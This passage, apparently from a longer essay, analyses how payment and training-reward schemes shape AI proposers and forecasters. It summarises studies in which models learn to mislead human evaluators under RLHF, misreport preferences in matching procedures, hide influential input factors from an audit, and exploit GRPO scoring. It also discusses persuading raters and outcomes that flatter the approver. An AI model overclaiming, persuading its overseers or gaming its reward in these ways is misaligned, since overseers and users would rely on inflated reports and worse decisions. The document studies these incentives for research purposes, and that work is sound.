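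Suppose a single expert's research would raise the approver's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, and the approver offers half of any improvement over 0.3. The expert would receive 0.1, so it does the research only if the research costs less than that. If the research is free, the approver pays 0.1 more than it needs to. If the research costs slightly more than 0.1, the expert doesn't do it, and the approver misses a net gain of almost 0.1. A larger share would lead the expert to do more of the worthwhile research but increase the overpayment, and a smaller share would have the opposite effects.

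Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this reasoning holds generally. With $n$ experts, the approver should pay each $1/(n+1)$ of the profit, measured from the best choice it could have made without research. The approver's regret is then at most $n/(n+1)$ of the expected profit from the best research, before costs. No other contract guarantees regret this low, even one that also requires forecasts.

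The guarantee is weak when there are many experts. With ten experts, each would get one eleventh of the profit, and the regret could be as much as ten elevenths. The guarantee also applies only if the experts settle on a good equilibrium. For example, if the approver needs evidence from two experts and either piece is useless alone, neither expert has a reason to pay for research unless the other does. The experts may also owe money when the project does badly.

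The approver can lower its maximum regret if it knows more about the experts. Suppose they all have access to the same evidence at the same cost, and the approver either needs every piece or loses nothing by missing one. For two experts, the best shares are then 40 and 20 percent, and the maximum regret falls from two thirds to 60 percent. The shares differ even though the experts are identical, because the larger share can cover the cost of research when one expert's research is enough.

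### Why search and persuasion are hard to separate

An approver can get honest reports for very little money. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that in models without research costs, the approver could pay an expert a trillionth of its profit. It has to pay more to get proposers to search for better plans. For example, a proposer will gain from spending 0.01 to raise its plan's expected value from 0.3 to 0.5 only if its share is more than 5 percent. If the approver pays that share only to the proposer whose plan it chooses, a proposer who hasn't improved its plan expects to gain more than 0.015 by getting it chosen over a better one.

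A proposer can also persuade the approver instead of searching for a better plan. Suppose its plan has a 0.3 chance of success, searching would raise that to 0.5 at a cost of $c$, and the rival's plan has a 0.4 chance. Success is worth 1, and the winner gets 10 percent of the outcome. If the proposer can talk the approver into choosing its unimproved plan at a cost of 0.01, persuasion earns it $0.03-0.01=0.02$ and searching earns it $0.05-c$, so it searches only if $c$ is below 0.03. If persuasion were impossible, it would search at any cost up to 0.05. For costs between 0.03 and 0.05, the approver therefore gets a plan with a 0.3 chance instead of one with a 0.5 chance.

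The approver can avoid this conflict by paying the share whichever plan it chooses, or by making the winner pay the second-highest bid. It can also choose a plan at random and divide the winner's share by the winning plan's probability of being chosen. B's proposer then expects $0.3s$ whatever B's probability of being chosen, and $0.5s$ if it improves B.

The table compares the schemes when the rival's plan has a 0.4 chance. It leaves out the cost of effort and assumes that any forecasts are honest:

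| Scheme | Proposer's gain from raising its plan from 0.3 to 0.5 | Proposer's gain from making the approver favor the unimproved plan |
|---|---|---|
| Approval pay of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share if chosen | $0.5s$ | $0.3s$ |
| Common share | $0.1s$ | $-0.1s$ |
| Second-price auction | $0.1s$ | $-0.1s$ (by outbidding the rival) |
| Random choice, reweighted Brier score | −0.04 | 0 |
| Zero-sum accuracy score | 0 | 0 |
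| Random choice, reweighted share | $0.2s$ | 0 |

The approver gains 0.1 from the improvement and loses 0.1 by choosing the unimproved plan, so only the common share and the auction give the proposer a fixed fraction of both amounts. The reweighted share rewards search more strongly, but it also pays for improvements that the approver can't use. Raising a plan from 0.1 to 0.3 would also earn the proposer $0.2s$, even though the rival's plan would still be better. The approver would still have to adopt whichever plan the draw picks, even if it is the worse one.

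## From payment to training: what is known about AI models

The comparison of search and persuasion was based on a proposer that weighs effort against pay, but a language model in training has nothing to spend pay on. Many of the earlier results also apply to training rewards, though some details change. For example, the size of the proposer's share can stop mattering.

### Rewards instead of money

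Since a training reward can be negative, the developer has to decide what reward to give an output without a forecast. Under the penalty form of the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects between −0.25 and 0, so a reward of 0 for not forecasting would make that the best choice. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model to forecast real events and gave −1 to any output without a valid probability. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same in *FutureWorld*.

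In a common training method called *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), the model answers each prompt several times. Each answer's reward is then adjusted by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Subtracting the average cancels any fixed fee that every answer receives. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the share, so a 1 percent share trains the model just as a 10 percent share does. A larger share therefore doesn't make the model search more unless the reward also includes a penalty for effort, such as one for long answers. A bonus for being chosen doesn't cancel, because only some answers in the group receive it.

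The division can also make a proper scoring rule reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose the model gives two forecasts for plan B, an honest 0.3 and a forecast of 0. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast earns 0.09 more on average. But when there are only two answers and their rewards differ, the division gives +1 to the higher reward and −1 to the lower, however small the difference. The forecast of 0 scores higher whenever B fails, which is 70 percent of the time, so it averages +0.4 and the honest forecast averages −0.4.

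Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence. With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 100 percent. When they removed the division, the share was 7.9 percent. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of the same drift toward the extremes after long training and suggests stopping early.

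Shares have the same problem when a simulator can try several plans side by side. Suppose one plan always yields 0.5, while another yields 0.6 nine times out of ten and loses 10 otherwise. The second plan loses 0.46 on average, but it wins 90 percent of the comparisons, so the method trains the model to propose it.

### Copies of one model

Rival proposers may be copies of one model, as in El and Zou's experiment, where the same model wrote both competing messages. Whether the copies compete depends on how training assigns the reward. If a proposer receives a share $s$ of the outcome only when its plan is chosen, the expected reward is $0.5s$ for A's proposer if A is chosen and $0.3s$ for B's proposer if B is chosen. If the developer credits each output with only its own reward, the model learns to argue for whichever plan it wrote.

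If the developer instead credits both outputs with the total, each copy does better when A wins. The share if chosen then works like a common share for the choice between A and B. It still pays nothing when the approver keeps the status quo, so both copies gain when the approver accepts a plan that is worse than doing nothing.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* uses the fact that a model need not remember its earlier runs. In one version of its second opinion mechanism, a single system fills the role of every expert. Each run receives the previous run's list of possible results and submits its own, until the lists stop changing.

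Without memory, the copies can't punish each other for breaking an agreement, though copies that reason alike may not need one.

### Does a model follow its incentives?

Training makes rewarded behavior more common, but it doesn't necessarily make reward the model's goal. If a model never tries persuasion during training, the reward can't reinforce it. A model that learned persuasive habits elsewhere may keep them under a scheme that doesn't reward them.

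Forecasting models often train on events they can't affect, so nothing in their training rewards steering a decision. Hudson lists four ways in which a forecaster could still come to do it:

- The model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score.
- Developers or markets might keep whichever models score best, including those that score well because of their influence.
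- A model trained on historical data might carry on pursuing accuracy after release, when it knows that its forecasts affect the results.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment.

There is evidence that models respond to incentives they can work out from the rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested AI agents in procedures that match participants with places according to their stated preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, where participants can benefit from hiding their real first choice, the agents misreported their preferences extensively when doing so helped them. In some other procedures, how often they told the truth depended on the model.

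In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a problem much like scoring only the chosen plan's forecast. A model answers a question and then reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A checker alters some of the parts, measures how often the answer changes, and penalizes the model by the squared error of its report. The checker can't test everything, so it concentrates on the parts the model rated as important.

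This rewards the model for hiding parts that affect its answer. Suppose altering a certain part changes the answer half the time, and the checker tries it three times. If the model honestly reports 0.5, it loses about 0.08 on average when checked, because three trials give a noisy estimate. It can avoid that loss by reporting 0, since the part is then never checked. If the checker adds a bonus for each reported part that it checks, the model gains by exaggerating the effect of parts that don't matter. The constant in the Brier score had the same two effects on rival proposers. The remedy is to give every part some chance of being checked whatever the model reports, which is similar to choosing plans at random.

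Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, the models switched between hiding and honesty almost every time the checking rule changed. Models can therefore recognize such an incentive and act on it. The test doesn't show that training on the scores alone would teach them to do this, and it didn't give the models any plans to promote.

### Persuasion after the decision

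If the approver also rates the result, a proposer can persuade it twice. The table shows what B's proposer would want the approver to record after carrying out plan B:

| Scheme | Pay if the approver records a success | Pay if the approver records a failure | Record that pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval pay of 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Share of any kind | $s$ | 0 | Success |
| Brier score, forecast of 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | Failure |
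| Brier score, forecast of 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | Success |
| Zero-sum score, identical forecasts | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A forecaster that expects to control how the outcome is recorded can forecast certain success and then argue that the plan succeeded. This would let it beat an honest rival even under zero-sum scoring.

If proposers can fool the rater, the common share also works less well before the decision. Suppose A's failures are obvious, but B's proposer can pass off 40 percent of B's failures as successes. The approver then records a success for B 58 percent of the time, so a common share pays $0.58s$ for B and $0.5s$ for A. B's proposer gains from persuading the approver to choose B whenever it can disguise more than about 29 percent of B's failures. The common share removes the reward for persuasion only if the proposers can't influence the measurement.

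### Raters who cannot check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval taught models to mislead. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a second model to imitate people's ratings and uses that model's ratings as the reward. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for a hurried human check. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

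Evaluators approved more of the models' work after training, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, although the work was hardly more often correct. They also accepted more of the wrong work:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
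| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Training cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The model that supplied the reward was not given the stories, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

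Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full text. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

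In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team stood by its claim. The team argued that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the story imitates the situation of people who don't have time to check a long document.

The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it fits the theory of approval pay. Persuasion was the only way for the model to increase its reward when the judge couldn't check an answer and the model couldn't find the right one, but being right worked better when both had the text. An approver looking at an ambitious plan may be closer to the first situation, because nobody can look up whether the plan will work.

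### Feedback after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared ratings given before the rater learns the result with ratings given after. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, who could buy one of three products or nothing. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features, so the shopper had to ask about them. Another language model played the shoppers and judged the conversations.

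In one version, the judge rated each conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, called *hindsight simulation*, the judge first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The chatbot received a rating whatever the shopper chose, even if the shopper bought nothing, so the second version resembles a common share.

The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. They counted a purchase that failed the requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable product:

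| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the result (1 to 5) | Rating after the result (1 to 5) | Actual value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, training on immediate ratings led a related model to claim that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

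Hindsight helps because the simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. Liang and colleagues point out that this protection remains even if the simulation is inaccurate, since the chatbot's claims can't bias the errors in its favor. But the simulated results were simple facts about products. A proposer would have much more to argue about if a judge had to decide whether a reorganization helped a company.

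### Is a result easier to judge than a forecast?

Hudson prefers scoring forecasts because paying for outcomes requires specifying the approver's values, and because an outcome might change those values or how the approver reports them. Hudson has also argued that anyone who could specify their values correctly could simply train an AI system to maximize them.

Oesterheld replied that the approver only has to say how good the actual result was, and doesn't need a formula for every possible result. An approver who chooses by forecasts has to compare the probabilities of many results under every option. Oesterheld worries that this gives AI systems more opportunity to deceive, because they could search for options whose forecasts look good instead of options that are good.

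The shopping experiment supports Oesterheld on the first point, because the judge compared conversations only in light of what the shopper ended up with. The earlier example of replacing an old software system supports the second, because accurate forecasts misled the approver by combining minor and major failures. Nobody would confuse the two after a major failure, but by then it is too late to change the decision, and the lesson can only improve later proposals.

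Oesterheld's worry about deception is weaker for Hudson's zero-sum scheme, as long as the forecasters have the same information and no other reason to want a particular plan.

Rare disasters are hard for both methods. If each plan has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, a proposer with a share will usually be paid in full many times before the approver sees a disaster. A forecast could warn the approver in advance, but on average the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who reports no risk by only one millionth more than one who reports the true risk.

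Hudson's strongest point is about outcomes that change the approver. Suppose plan B includes flattering reports that lead the approver to rate any result 0.3 higher. B's average rating rises to 0.6, above A's 0.5, so a common share rewards B's proposer for getting B chosen. Scoring forecasts avoids this only if the forecasts describe facts that the approver can judge by its current values. If they predict how satisfied the approver will be, an honest forecast will also favor B.

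As Oesterheld noted, the approver can also combine the two methods by choosing a proposal based on forecasts and paying the proposer a share of the outcome afterward. Paying for results works best when someone the proposer can't influence can check the result, and worst when the plan itself can change the judge.

*MONA* (2025) gives another reason for caution about paying for results. An agent rewarded for the final outcome of many steps can learn a strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* instead rewards each step separately, adding the overseer's estimate of how much the step improved future prospects. The agent gains nothing from an early step that is useful only as part of a hidden scheme. This brings back a form of approval pay, and the agent may still try to make a single step look better than it is. *MONA* treats this risk as acceptable because cheating within one step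 is easier to address than cheating spread over many.

### Training on forecasts of real events

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, gave a probability and received the negative Brier score. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating a question would have taught it the answer. On 1,265 later questions, the researchers compared forecasts that each combined seven runs of the trained model with three alternatives:

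| Forecaster | Average squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Han and colleagues trained three small open models on new questions every day for eight days. Each model searched the web before forecasting, and the system looked up the results the next evening. Accuracy and calibration generally improved. On average, about 36 percent of the questions had no available result by then, and the researchers dropped them. Dropping unresolved questions does little harm when the forecaster can't affect the events, but a proposer could exploit the same rule by favoring plans whose failures take a long time to appear.

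*Future-as-Label* (2026) rewards forecasts of real events with the logarithmic score, and a separate system determines what happened. These studies show that developers can train models on scores for real-world forecasts, and that accuracy can improve. But no decisions depended on the forecasts, so the models had none to influence.

The same protection can extend to some recommendations. *Beyond Self-Resolution* proposes scoring a recommendation against an outside fact, whether or not the approver follows it. For example, a company deciding whether to insure a shipment against storms will learn whether a storm came even if it doesn't buy the insurance. It can calculate what each adviser's recommendation would have been worth and pay accordingly, so an adviser gains nothing from having its recommendation followed. This doesn't work for plans A and B, because no one can learn whether a plan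 succeeds without carrying it out.

### A test that would compare the schemes

No published experiment appears to have compared outcome shares with forecast scores by training competing AI proposers under each. Software repair would suit such an experiment. Each plan would be a repair to a faulty program, and hidden tests would determine whether it worked. Researchers could privately test every repair, including rejected ones, but base the training reward only on the result of the repair the approver chose.

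The researchers would train identical models under three schemes: a share of the outcome if the model's plan is chosen, a common share that is also paid if the status quo is kept, and a Brier score for the chosen plan. Every model would get the same repairs and the same approver, and would write a forecast and an argument for its assigned repair. The researchers would have to decide in advance what a rejected forecaster earns. If rejected proposers earn zero, then in theory they will exaggerate when the chosen proposer earns 1 minus the Brier penalty, and undersell their own plans when the chosen proposer only incurs the penalty.

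The two most important measurements would be overclaiming and the quality of the choice. Overclaiming is the average stated chance of success minus the fraction of repairs that work, including the rejected ones. The quality of the choice is the success rate of the chosen repairs compared with that of the best repairs on offer. The researchers would need about 1,600 decisions per scheme to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50 to 45 percent. They would also need several training runs, since a model might learn a persuasive trick in one run but not in another.

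A second round could let the models write their own repairs, which would show whether a scheme that reduces overclaiming also reduces search. A third round could replace the hidden tests with the approver's ratings, to measure persuasion after the fact. If models trained under the share-if-chosen scheme overclaimed no more than those trained under the common-share scheme, that would suggest training of this length doesn't teach models to exploit the incentive. If they overclaimed more and the approver chose worse repairs, the incentive would be a practical problem for developers.
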